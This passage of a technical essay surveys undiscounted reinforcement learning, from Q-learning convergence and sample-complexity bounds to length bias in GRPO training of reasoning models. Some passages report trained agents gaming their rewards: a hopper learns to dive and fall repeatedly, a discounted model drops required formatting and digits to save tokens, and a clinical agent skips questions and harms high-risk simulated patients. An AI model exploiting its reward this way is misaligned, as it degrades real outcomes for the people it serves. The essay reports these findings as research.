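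The algorithm still often found a good policy long before it could show that the policy was good. On nine standard benchmark models, the learned policy settled at its final success rate at stage 2 in the median case. On a model of the dining philosophers, a classic problem about sharing resources, the policy was optimal at stage 2, but the bounds on its chance of success only began to close around stage 16.

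### The longest wait in place of the discount factor

Chang and Bansal's algorithm, Quasar, does not need a model. It is ordinary Q-learning, which keeps one value estimate for each action in each state and adjusts it after every step. They set γ to 1 and fix the value of the goal at 1 and of every other final state at 0.

The usual convergence proof for Q-learning relies on the discount to shrink the errors. Chang and Bansal use a property of the model instead. Let T(s) be the longest expected time, under any policy, until an attempt from state s ends. They track the error in each state divided by T(s), rather than the error itself.

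To see why this quantity shrinks, suppose the error in every state is at most c · T(s). One step from s uses up one step of the remaining time, so the expected value of T in the next state is at most T(s) − 1. After an exact update, the error at s is therefore at most

c · (T(s) − 1) = c · T(s) · (1 − 1/T(s)).

The largest weighted error is multiplied by a factor of at most 1 − 1/max T, where max T is the largest of these times over all states. The agent doesn't have to know max T, but max T must be finite, so the model must not let the agent postpone the end forever. In go-or-wait, max T is infinite and the factor is 1, so the errors need not shrink unless the designer first collapses the end component.

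In the three-route example, max T is 500 and the factor is 0.998, so the guaranteed rate of convergence is the same as with a discount factor of 0.998. However, the values converge to the true chances of success, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99. Delay therefore slows learning without lowering the value of a slow route. Adding the million-step route would raise the factor to 0.999999, even if the agent never ended up using it.

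The theorem applies to both of Yang and colleagues' models because the agent can't stay at the start forever, but max T is 1/p. As p shrinks, the factor approaches 1 and the guaranteed rate of convergence approaches zero.

Chang and Bansal prove that the estimates still converge with probability 1 when the updates use sampled transitions instead of being exact, provided the agent keeps trying every action and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. From some point on, the greedy policy is exactly optimal. As with Palasamudram and colleagues' result, the theorem gives no way to tell when that point has been reached.

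### Nine benchmarks

Chang and Bansal tested two versions of Quasar on the same nine models. The online version updates each estimate as the agent moves. Backward replay makes the updates after the attempt ends, working from the last step to the first. The table shows the median final error, over five runs, in the estimated chance of success from the start.

| Benchmark | Shortest distance to the goal | Best chance of success | Error, backward replay | Error, online |
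|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 2 | 1 | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00013 |
| philosophers.3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.000015 |
| rabin.3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.000017 |
| pacman | 7 | 0.551 | 0.00001 | 0.00016 |
| ij.10 | 9 | 1 | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.55 |
| consensus.2 | 12 | 1 | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 |
| zeroconf | 17 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| csma | 47 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| firewire | 76 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Backward replay converged on all nine. The online version did well when the goal was near but failed when it was far away. On firewire, where the goal is 76 steps from the start, backward replay needed 215 samples to converge. The online version's error was still 1.0 after 280 million samples, although every attempt had reached the goal.

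These figures measure how accurately the algorithm estimates the chance of success, and in several models that is not the same as choosing good actions. On firewire, the agent explored by acting at random and still always reached the goal, so any policy would probably have been optimal. Chang and Bansal's proof that backward replay can be exact after one successful attempt assumes that every final state the agent can reach is a goal, in which case no policy can fail. On zeroconf, the final error is as large as the true value, so an estimate of 0 counts as converged. Only pacman and csma have a maximum chance of success well away from 0 and 1, and backward replay needed about 10,000 samples on pacman and about 10 million on csma.

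The comparison with Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm also depends on the measure. On rabin.3, that algorithm needed 930 million samples to estimate the chance of success to within 0.01, and backward replay needed 7. But in their own tests, the policy had already settled after about 450,000 samples.

Both sets of experiments show that agents can learn to maximise the chance of arrival without a discount, but not how much caution this adds. Neither set included a discounted agent trained on the same models to compare failure rates, and neither reported how long the learned policies took to arrive.

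### How averaging can bring back the hurry

Chang and Bansal use a small example to show how reachability problems differ from shortest-path problems. One action leads straight to the goal, and another also leads there with certainty, but through a chain of k other states. Both actions have a reachability value of 1, so both are optimal for reachability. If each step costs 1, the direct action costs 1 and the chain costs k + 1, so a shortest-path agent strictly prefers the direct action.

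The online version of Quasar also favours the direct action, even though its objective does not. In the experiments, each estimate is the average of all its targets so far. Suppose the chain has one intermediate state. When the agent first enters the chain, that state has a value of 0, so the first target is 0. All later targets are 1, so the estimate is (N − 1)/N after N attempts, or 0.99 after 100. The direct action has an estimate of exactly 1 from its first trial. The difference shrinks with more attempts but never reaches 0, so a greedy agent always takes the direct action.

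On longer routes, this effect can make the agent choose a faster but less safe route. Suppose each step of the three routes passes through its own state. After a billion attempts at each route, the online estimate would be about 0.90 for the fast route and less than one in a million for the slow one. The slow route's estimate would take about 2 × 10²¹ attempts to get halfway to its true value of 0.99. The agent would therefore take the fast route throughout any realistic training, just as it does with a discount factor of 0.99, even though the slow route is better under its objective.

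Backward replay avoids this because the first success reaches the start in a single pass. But on a 50-step route, the repeated averaging preserves the first outcome for an impractically long time. If the first attempt at the slow route succeeds, the estimate stays near 1 and the agent chooses correctly, but in the one case in a hundred where it fails, the estimate stays near 0.

The convergence theorem also permits larger step sizes, which reduce the influence of early targets faster. With a step size of 1/N^0.7 instead of 1/N, the online estimate for the slow route would get halfway to its true value after about 10,000 attempts. So under the same undiscounted objective, the step size can determine whether the agent learns the safe route or keeps taking the fast one.

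## Weak signals and the data needed to learn without discounting

A good step size helps an agent only after it has reached the goal. Before that, a goal reward gives it nothing to learn from. If all its value estimates start at 0, each update leaves them at 0, and backward replay has no successful episode to replay.

After the first success, learning depends on how much the values of good and wasteful actions differ. Suppose the agent is d steps from the goal and can either go straight there or waste one step first. With a discounted goal reward, going straight is worth γ^d and wasting a step is worth γ^(d+1), so the gap is

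γ^d(1 − γ).

At γ = 1, a step towards the goal and a step away from it have the same value at every distance, as long as the agent can still reach the goal.

| Steps from the goal | Gap at γ = 0.99 | Gap at γ = 0.999 | Gap at γ = 1 | Gap with a step cost of 1 and γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0090 | 0.0010 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.0061 | 0.0010 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.00007 | 0.0006 | 0 | 1 |

The discounted signal is also weak. The gap is largest at γ = d/(d + 1), but even then it is only 0.0073 at 50 steps and 0.0007 at 500, and no single γ maximizes it at both distances. A step cost gives a gap of 1 at every distance, but its values also cover a wider range. As a share of that range, the gap at 500 steps is 0.002, about three times the largest gap possible with discounting at that distance.

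An undiscounted goal reward still carries information about the risk of failure, but not about delay. The fast and slow routes differ in value by 0.09 at γ = 1, compared with 0.05 at γ = 0.999, and about 50 attempts at each route would usually show which is safer. But an agent with no reason to be efficient may wander, and so complete fewer attempts to learn from.

### A chain that defeats random search

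Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, analysed how long Q-learning takes to reach a goal for the first time. One example in Koenig's thesis, which contains the derivations, is a chain of n states with the start at one end and the goal at the other. At the start, the agent can only move forward. In every state between the start and the goal, it can move one state forward or go all the way back to the start.

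If the values start at 0 and the only reward is at the goal, all the values stay at 0 until the agent arrives. The agent has to choose between equal values, and if it does so at random, it performs a random walk. (If it always took the first action on its list, it might go round in circles forever.) On average the random walk takes

3 · 2^(n−2) − 2

steps, which roughly doubles with each extra state. Discounting makes no difference, because 0.99 times 0 is still 0.

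With a reward of −1 per step, the values change from the first step. With a step size of 1, which is enough when actions have no random effects, Q-learning sets the value of the action just tried to −1 plus the best value in the next state. An action that leads back to the start soon has a lower value than one the agent hasn't tried, so the agent stops repeating it.

| Steps from start to goal | Goal reward, values start at 0 (average steps) | Step cost, values start at 0 (most steps possible) |
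|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,534 | 154 |
| 20 | 1,572,862 | 609 |
| 50 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 3,774 |

The limits in the last column come from tracking the sum of all the action values. The agent always takes an action with the highest value, so each update replaces the value of the current state with the value of the next state minus 1. Over the whole walk these state values cancel, so the sum falls by exactly 1 per step. But no action's value can fall below its true value, which is minus the number of steps needed to reach the goal after choosing it. For the 50-step chain, these step counts add up to 3,774, so the agent must reach the goal within 3,774 steps.

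Koenig and Simmons prove a general version for models without randomness in which the agent can reach the goal from every state. If there are at most n² actions in total, Q-learning with a step cost reaches the goal within on the order of n³ steps, and some models require that many. If the agent also learns a model of what its actions do, a related algorithm needs only on the order of n² steps.

### The cure is a charge for time

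Changing the initial values also works. Suppose the agent has a discounted goal reward and all its values start at 1. Trying an action that doesn't reach the goal lowers its value to γ or less, which again steers the agent towards actions it has tried less. Koenig shows that, until it reaches the goal, this agent makes exactly the same choices as one with an undiscounted step cost, provided both break ties the same way.

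Optimistic initial values fail at γ = 1, because each update replaces a 1 with another 1. They help here only because discounting lowers them with every step. Both remedies penalize the agent for taking time, one through a step cost and the other through the discount. Koenig proves that, with a step cost, the discounted and undiscounted versions of this search take the same actions until the first success.

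Learning the correct values wouldn't help an agent with an undiscounted goal reward reach the goal faster either. On the chain, the agent can always return to the start and try again, so every action has a true value of 1. An agent that used these values and broke ties at random would still follow a random walk, averaging 1.7 × 10¹⁵ steps per attempt on the 50-step chain.

A designer can penalize time in the exploration rule instead of the objective. Koenig describes a method by Thrun that keeps a separate count of how often the agent has tried each action and uses the counts to explore in polynomial time. The counts have to include information from later states, because choosing the action tried least often in the current state can take as long on the chain as the random walk does on average. With a suitable exploration rule, the agent can still judge the finished policies by their chance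 of success alone.

These results assume that no mistake is permanent, so they leave out dead ends, the danger that matters most for the three routes. An agent that explores every untried action may walk into one. The exponential chain is an extreme case. Koenig knew of no real task that resembled it, and found that searching is much easier when the agent can undo each move, as in a maze or a sliding-tile puzzle.

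### Why cheap steps need more data

Finding the goal once is easier than finding a nearly optimal policy. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, which Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues first presented in 2021, gives the number of simulator queries that are enough for a stochastic shortest path problem. Let c be the smallest cost of any step, B the highest optimal expected cost from any state, and ε the permitted error. With S states, A actions and at most Γ possible next states per action, the leading term is

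B³ΓSA / (cε²),

ignoring logarithms. If c falls to a tenth of its value and B stays the same, this term becomes ten times as large. (Scaling every cost down together changes nothing if the permitted error shrinks in proportion.)

Small errors in the estimated probabilities build up over a journey. If the expected total cost is B and every step costs at least c, the journey takes at most B/c steps on average. A small c therefore allows very long journeys, and the learner needs more accurate estimates to predict their cost, or even to determine whether a policy ever reaches the goal. B isn't known in advance, so the algorithm starts with a guess of 1, collects enough samples for that guess, and doubles the guess until the results are consistent.

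In a discounted problem, 1/(1 − γ) has the same role as B/c. The worst-case number of samples grows as 1/(1 − γ)³, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by 1,000 for the same permitted error. A designer who makes the agent more patient by raising γ, rather than by removing the discount, therefore also needs more data in the worst case.

When some steps are free, Tarbouriech and colleagues fall back on their time limit of θ times the shortest possible expected arrival time from each state. The learner only has to do nearly as well as the best policy within that limit. To find such a policy, the algorithm raises any cost below a small amount ν to ν, where

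ν = ε / (2θD)

and D is an estimate of the longest of these shortest times. With ε = 0.01, θ = 10 and D = 500, the charge is one millionth per step. The leading term now grows as θ/ε³, so halving the permitted error takes eight times as much data instead of four. Doubling θ, to compete with policies that take twice as long, doubles it.

### When no amount of data is enough

Tarbouriech and colleagues conjectured that a dependence on B/c was unavoidable. *Reaching Goals is Hard* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2022) proved this, even for problems where the optimal policy reaches the goal quickly.

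Their proof uses a single state with many actions that have nearly the same expected total cost. One action has a high cost per step but usually reaches the goal soon, while the others have a low cost per step and rarely reach it on any given try. The quick action is slightly better, but to be sure of that, the learner has to try every slow action many times, because successes are too rare for a few tries to rule out that it is the best. The lower the smallest step cost, the slower these alternatives can be, and the more data the learner needs to rule them out, even if it ends up choosing the quick action.

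Chen and colleagues show that when the smallest cost is zero, some problems are impossible to learn from any fixed number of samples. In their example, which resembles go-or-wait, the agent can go to the goal at a cost of 1/2 or wait for free. In one version, each step of waiting has a tiny chance of moving the agent to the goal at no cost, so it should wait. In the other, each step of waiting has a tiny chance of moving it to a second state from which reaching the goal costs 1, so it should go.

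For any number of samples, the chance can be too small to detect, as in Yang and colleagues' argument about "eventually reach the goal". Whichever action the learner recommends, its cost is 1/2 above the optimum in some problem consistent with the data. Here the difficulty arises even though the agent can reach the goal in one step.

Chen and colleagues also show that a bound on time can replace the step cost. The table omits constants and logarithms, and B refers to the best policy among those the learner has to match.

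| What the learner can rely on | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Every step costs at least c | B³SA / (cε²) |
| The optimal policy takes at most T steps on average | TB²SA / ε² |
| It only has to match policies that take at most T steps on average | TB²SA / ε² |
| No positive minimum cost and no time bound | No fixed number is always enough |

Raising the time bound from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the data requirement by ten if B stays the same. But a time bound does not penalize the agent for each step, so the agent need not prefer the faster of two policies that both meet the bound. These guarantees require some limit on how far ahead the learner has to look, and a preference for speed is only one way to set that limit.

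All of this assumes a simulator that can start from any state. Without one, the learner has to travel to each state it tests, and Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples can then grow exponentially, much as on Koenig's chain. Efficient learning becomes possible again if the learner can always go straight to the goal for a fixed penalty. This resembles Kolobov and colleagues' option of giving up for a penalty.

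### Counting the cost of learning

Regret is a less demanding measure. It is the agent's total cost over K attempts minus the optimal policy's expected total cost over K attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that regret stays bounded even when some steps are free. The agent can keep changing its policy, even mid-attempt, and never has to commit to one. Regret also measures cost rather than time, so waiting at no cost doesn't increase it.

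*OPSRL-SSP* describes an algorithm that draws several plausible models from its current beliefs and plans with the most favourable transitions. Its regret is at most of order

B√(SAK) + BS²A,

again ignoring logarithms. The first term matches the best that any algorithm can guarantee, so the average excess cost per attempt falls to a tenth when the number of attempts grows a hundredfold. Earlier algorithms of another type had already reached this rate. The advance is that a method based on sampling from beliefs now reaches it too, without the extra factor of √S in the previous version.

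The bound does not grow with the optimal policy's arrival time, except perhaps logarithmically, but only if every step has a positive cost. When some steps have zero cost, the algorithm again relies on raising the costs slightly. Chen and colleagues had proved that, for general costs, a learner without prior knowledge cannot avoid some dependence on arrival time, so waiting at zero cost remains the hard case for regret as well.

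### Step costs on real robots

Practitioners often avoid a constant step cost because they expect it to teach too little. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated two-joint arm that had to move its fingertip to a target. They trained it in three ways with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for robot control:

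- A guiding reward penalised the distance to the target at each step and added 1 while the fingertip was inside it.
- A contact reward gave 1 for each step inside the target and 0 otherwise.
- A step cost of 1 applied until the arm reached the target and almost stopped, which ended the attempt.

The step cost led to the slowest and most variable learning, but its final policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. On the hard version, they also scored better on the guiding reward than the policies trained on that reward.

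Success depended on how often the untrained arm hit the target by accident. As a rule of thumb, Vasan and colleagues aimed for ten hits in 20,000 steps and adjusted the time limit on each attempt to get them. A longer limit doesn't always help. On one real robot arm, random movements hit the target about 13 times with a six-second limit but only 8 times with a 30-second limit, probably because an arm stuck in a useless position stays there until the reset. With suitable limits, four different real robots learned to reach targets from camera images, each with between 1 and 4.5 hours of experience.

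These results support the theory that a step cost can work if the agent sometimes finds the goal. They don't test learning without a discount, because Vasan and colleagues defined the task without one but trained with γ = 0.99. At that value, the discounted cost is 99.3 for reaching the goal in 500 steps and 100 for never reaching it, so the training signal barely separates a very late arrival from failure. The tasks also had no permanent dead ends, so faster policies were simply better.

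Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, studied a similar arm that received a reward of 100 for each target it reached, after which a new target appeared. When they moved the arm back to its starting position every 50 steps, it learned the task. Without these resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, because the arm often stood still or pushed against its joint limit. Making its actions more random whenever progress stalled recovered much of the lost performance. Here too, discounting did not give the agent the help it needed to find rewards.

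### Average reward in deep learning

In tasks with a reward at every step, exploration is less of an obstacle, and researchers can test average-reward methods more directly. In an early success, *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) adapted TRPO, a discounted algorithm that keeps each policy update small, to maximise the average reward. The adapted version, ATRPO, learned to control simulated robots that had to run as fast as possible without falling. During training, a robot that fell received a penalty of 100 and then continued from a new position.

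On the simplest of the three robots, TRPO did as well as ATRPO when it used the best discount factor tested. On the humanoid, the hardest, ATRPO scored 50.1% higher than TRPO over runs of up to 1,000 steps and 913% higher over runs of up to 10,000. All ten humanoids trained with ATRPO completed 10,000 steps without falling, while those trained with discounting lasted a median of about 450 steps and a maximum of 4,806.

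In the discounted algorithm's best run, the robot was faster at first but less steady, and it eventually fell. The average-reward robot was slightly slower and stayed upright. This is what we would expect if discounting encourages haste. The best discount factor for the humanoid was only 0.95, which shrinks the penalty for a fall 60 steps ahead from 100 to less than 5. But the speed comparison covers a single run, and the two algorithms also differ in how they estimate values, so the discounted objective may not be the only cause.

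A higher discount factor γ did not reliably improve TRPO. Zhang and Ross list several reasons from earlier research, including noisier updates and slower convergence. They also prove that TRPO's guarantee of improvement in average reward becomes uninformative as γ approaches 1, because the guarantee subtracts an error term that grows without limit. Their replacement guarantee depends on how quickly the agent moves between states instead of on γ.

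Later results are mixed. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) tests an average-reward version of SAC on six simulated robots. Three earlier average-reward algorithms, including ATRPO, failed to meaningfully solve the task on some of the harder robots. Average-reward learning can work on complex tasks, but success depends heavily on the algorithm.

Another approach keeps the discount and subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. When the average reward g is the same from every state, the discounted value contains a constant of g/(1 − γ), which is 1,000 times the average reward at γ = 0.999. Subtracting the average removes this constant, which a neural network would otherwise have to learn before it could represent the small differences between actions. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* reports that SAC with this change matched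 ordinary SAC on all the benchmark robots tested and was less sensitive to the discount factor, especially close to 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that the change helps a range of algorithms in robot control and Atari games.

The same experiments include a trained robot that behaves like the delivery robot that restarts after every attempt. A simulated one-legged hopper earned rewards for moving forward and staying up. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the end of the episode, so that a fall only put the robot back on its feet. In most runs it then earned a higher average reward than ordinary SAC, but collected less between resets than it would have by standing still. It had learned to dive forward, fall and start again, because diving is faster than hopping. The algorithm still used a discount, but diving also maximises the average reward,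 so removing the discount would not have solved the problem. Adding a penalty of 500 per fall and removing the constant reward for staying up brought back the hopping.

### Does discounting survive because it makes learning easier?

Zhang and Ross note that researchers train agents on the standard robot benchmarks with a discount but always evaluate them without one. This suggests that many designers discount because their algorithms work better that way, not because they value early rewards more. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) points out that errors are guaranteed to shrink during policy evaluation with discounting, but not with average reward, however they are measured. The first convergence proof for a standard average-reward method needed an assumption that fails even when the agent stores a separate value for each state. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward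 Q-Learning* (2026) adds that looking further ahead takes more samples, and proposes that several learners pool their results.

Some of this advantage may be temporary. *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) obtains a data requirement that grows as 1/ε², the same rate as for discounted problems. Further research can close whatever part of the remaining gap comes from missing proofs and immature algorithms. The part that comes from looking far ahead will remain, because a learner cannot judge slow routes without data about them.

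Designers also discount for reasons other than convenience. Vasan and colleagues wanted their robots to be quick, and Jackermeier and Abate kept the discount in DeepLTL because they wanted speed too. The hardest part of learning from a goal reward is finding the goal at all, and a discount doesn't help with that unless the initial values are high. So the argument explains much of current practice, but it doesn't show that a designer who wants a patient agent has to discount.

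Such a designer should be careful about keeping a discount only for training, because on the three routes, an algorithm that trains with γ = 0.99 learns to take the fast one, even if the designer evaluates the result by its chance of success. A time limit or an exploration bonus can make learning easier without ranking the fast route above the slow one, if the limit leaves enough time for the slow route and the bonus fades before the agent settles on a policy.

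## Language models trained without discounting

Reasoning models, language models that write out their working before they answer, are a large practical test of the undiscounted goal reward. At each step, the model writes one token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the question plus everything written so far. When the model ends its response, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. An attempt also ends if it reaches a token limit.

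*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1. The token limit already keeps the return finite, and discounting every token would greatly shrink the reward for a long response. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer after 5,000 tokens would be worth less than 1% of its undiscounted value.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many designers use, compares whole responses. In tasks with several turns, it usually treats the whole interaction as a single action, which leaves nothing to discount. *GEM* points out that this fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to solve problems quickly, so designers who want efficient agents adjust the maximum number of turns instead.

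Below the limit, equally correct responses therefore score the same whatever their length, just as the slow and very slow routes did. When responses grow during training, it may be because longer reasoning produces more correct answers, or because a detail of the training method favors longer responses among those with equal scores.

### Dividing by the length of the response

For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes a response's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The original version also divides each response's contribution to the training objective by the number of tokens in the response.

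Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that this division makes training favor certain response lengths even though the reward doesn't depend on length. Suppose four of eight responses are correct. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1.

| Response | Advantage | Weight on each token |
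|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

Both correct responses earn the same reward, but training reinforces each token of the short one ten times as strongly. It also discourages each token of the long wrong response a tenth as strongly as each token of the short wrong one. Correct responses therefore tend to become shorter and wrong ones longer. A discount would also favour short correct responses, but it would not favour long wrong ones, because wrong responses earn 0 at any length.

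The net effect on response length depends on how often the model is right. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), high accuracy shortens responses and low accuracy lengthens them, but the two effects generally balance in GRPO, so the bias matters more in a variant called GSPO. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that hard training questions lengthen responses until the model can solve most of them. The measured changes can be small: in *R²PO* (2026), correct answers to 100 school maths problems averaged 212 tokens both early and late in GRPO training, while wrong answers grew from 281 to 295.

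Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found the same division in all of them, although PPO's mathematical definition doesn't include it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths problems. Responses grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after progress slowed, while Dr. GRPO restrained this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. Many researchers had taken longer responses as a sign of better reasoning, and this experiment suggests they were partly right.

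### Growing answers to questions already solved

Answers can also grow longer on questions that the model already answers reliably. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on maths problems, with a correctness reward and a limit of 4,096 tokens. They selected test questions that the model answered reliably at one point in training and kept measuring its answers to them as training continued. Accuracy stayed roughly level while the answers grew longer. After 400 training steps, answers to the questions solved by step 100 were 43% longer than at the most concise checkpoint that was sufficiently accurate.

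This happens because the responses to a question can tie. If they are all correct, they all have an advantage of 0, and the question doesn't affect the update. Harder questions still change the parameters that all questions share, so habits learned on hard questions can spread to easy ones. When Wan and colleagues trained only on hard questions, the excess length rose from 43% to 55%.

The longer answers contained more words of hesitation and self-correction, but also more repeated phrases. The extra length did not make the model noticeably more accurate on those questions.

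Wan and colleagues' method breaks the tie between correct answers of different lengths without penalizing length. When every response to a question is correct, the model is trained to imitate a slightly older version of itself; on all other questions, ordinary training continues. In a longer run, the best version of this method cut the average answer to an easy question from 997 tokens to 859, while answers to hard questions grew from 2,329 to 2,511. Overall accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 42.9% for ordinary training. A designer can therefore discourage unnecessary length on easy questions while still allowing longer answers to hard ones.

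### The token limit as a deadline

A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer fails, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly published training system, treats such failures as noise in the reward, because penalizing them can teach the model that good reasoning is bad. One remedy, overlong filtering, leaves truncated responses out of the update, and it raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 36%. But the model then gets no signal that an unfinished response is a failure.

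Another remedy is to penalize length gradually. DAPO applies no penalty up to 16,384 tokens, then adds 1/4,096 per token until the penalty reaches 1 at the limit of 20,480. Before the penalty, correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens ends up with 0.5.

Between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens, the penalty works as a step cost. The slow route's chance of success is 0.09 higher, which adds 0.18 to the expected reward, the same amount as the penalty for 737 tokens. In that range, a faster route that is nine percentage points less accurate therefore has a higher expected reward if it saves more than 737 tokens. Below 16,384 tokens, saving tokens does not make up for any loss of accuracy.

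Adding this gradual penalty raised DAPO's accuracy from 38% to 41%, but neither it nor filtering helped when *VL Norm* (2025) tested both on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. The penalty led to the shortest responses, which limited exploration and performance, while filtering led to the longest. Designers still use such penalties, and in *ReSPO* (2026) the penalty starts at only 4,096 tokens.

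### The same training with and without a discount

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, by Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, tests how discounting affects a reasoning model. Its theorem that a Blackwell optimal policy puts success first and speed second also holds when the policies are restricted, for example to those a neural network can represent.

If the set is finite, such a policy exists, for the same reason as in a finite MDP. Language models can assign probabilities to tokens in infinitely many ways, but if the designer has the deployed model always write its most likely next token, only finitely many policies are possible.

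The proof uses a version of the earlier approximation of a policy's value near γ = 1. The error of this version is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H is the token limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the bound is 0.02 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999 it is 2.1, which is too large to be useful for values between 0 and 1.

In the experiments, Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the correctness reward by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers, which saved tokens.

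They also penalised large changes from a recent version of the model, because a discounted model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason. When shorter answers would have left the discounted model with less training data, they adjusted the number of attempts to keep the amounts of data comparable.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
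|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 217.6 | 170.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| AMC 2023 | Phi-4 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| AMC 2023 | Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| AIME 2025 | Phi-4 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
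| MINERVA | Phi-4 | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| MINERVA | Qwen2.5 14B | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| OLYMPIAD | Phi-4 | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| OLYMPIAD | Qwen2.5 14B | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Discounting shortened the responses in every comparison, by 13% to 43%. Accuracy fell in three of the twelve comparisons, by at most 1.2 percentage points. Much of what the undiscounted models wrote was evidently unnecessary for these problems, as we would expect when training does not penalize extra tokens.

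For each model and dataset, Ayoub and colleagues trained with several values of γ and reported the run with the shortest responses among those whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run's. The table is therefore good evidence that a harmless discount existed in these cases, but not that an arbitrary discount is harmless. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, stronger discounting kept shortening the responses but eventually reduced accuracy.

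The gains in accuracy should also be interpreted cautiously. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement from 14.0% to 19.3% means it solved an average of 5.8 problems instead of 4.2. At γ = 1, the optimal policy already has the highest possible accuracy on the training distribution, so any real gain from discounting must come from easier training or better generalisation to new problems.

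### Agents that pay for each question or turn

Shortcuts are easier to see in agents that gather information before acting. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a medical language model with 4 billion parameters on simulated patients. The model can ask about one finding at a time before it commits to an action, and the case ends after at most 10 or 12 turns. Its reward depends on how well the action suits the patient's hidden condition, with 0.03 deducted for each question. The table compares the model before and after GRPO training with this reward.

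| Task | Questions per case | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2.5 → 1.8 | 0.251 → 0.285 | 0.160 → 0.098 |
| Medication refills, after supervised training | 2.8 → 1.3 | 0.318 → 0.431 | 0.195 → 0.032 |
| Dosing | 2.8 → 1.4 | −0.022 → −0.012 | 0.396 → 0.627 |

In all three tasks, the model asked fewer questions and its average reward rose. In the first two, it also did worse on the patients in most danger. For one simulated abdominal emergency, the best policy is to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, but one trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient without emergency treatment. In the dosing task, the high-risk patients did better, but Murphy and Saenz attribute this to a habit of aggressive treatment rather than to better judgement.

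The penalty for asking questions cannot fully explain this haste. In the diagnosis task, the best policy under the same reward asks about 3.9 questions, so the trained model skipped questions that would have raised its reward despite the penalty. For the refill task, Murphy and Saenz conclude that asking fewer questions was the easiest way to raise the reward. In the diagnosis task, a training bonus for questions that reduced uncertainty raised the average reward to 0.313 and the high-risk reward to 0.157, but the model still asked only 2.1 questions.

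There is little evidence about high-risk cases because the test sets of 60 patients contained only two for diagnosis, seven for refills and six for dosing. Every version of the training reward penalized questions or encouraged the model to gather information, so the experiment can't show how many questions the model would have asked without either incentive.

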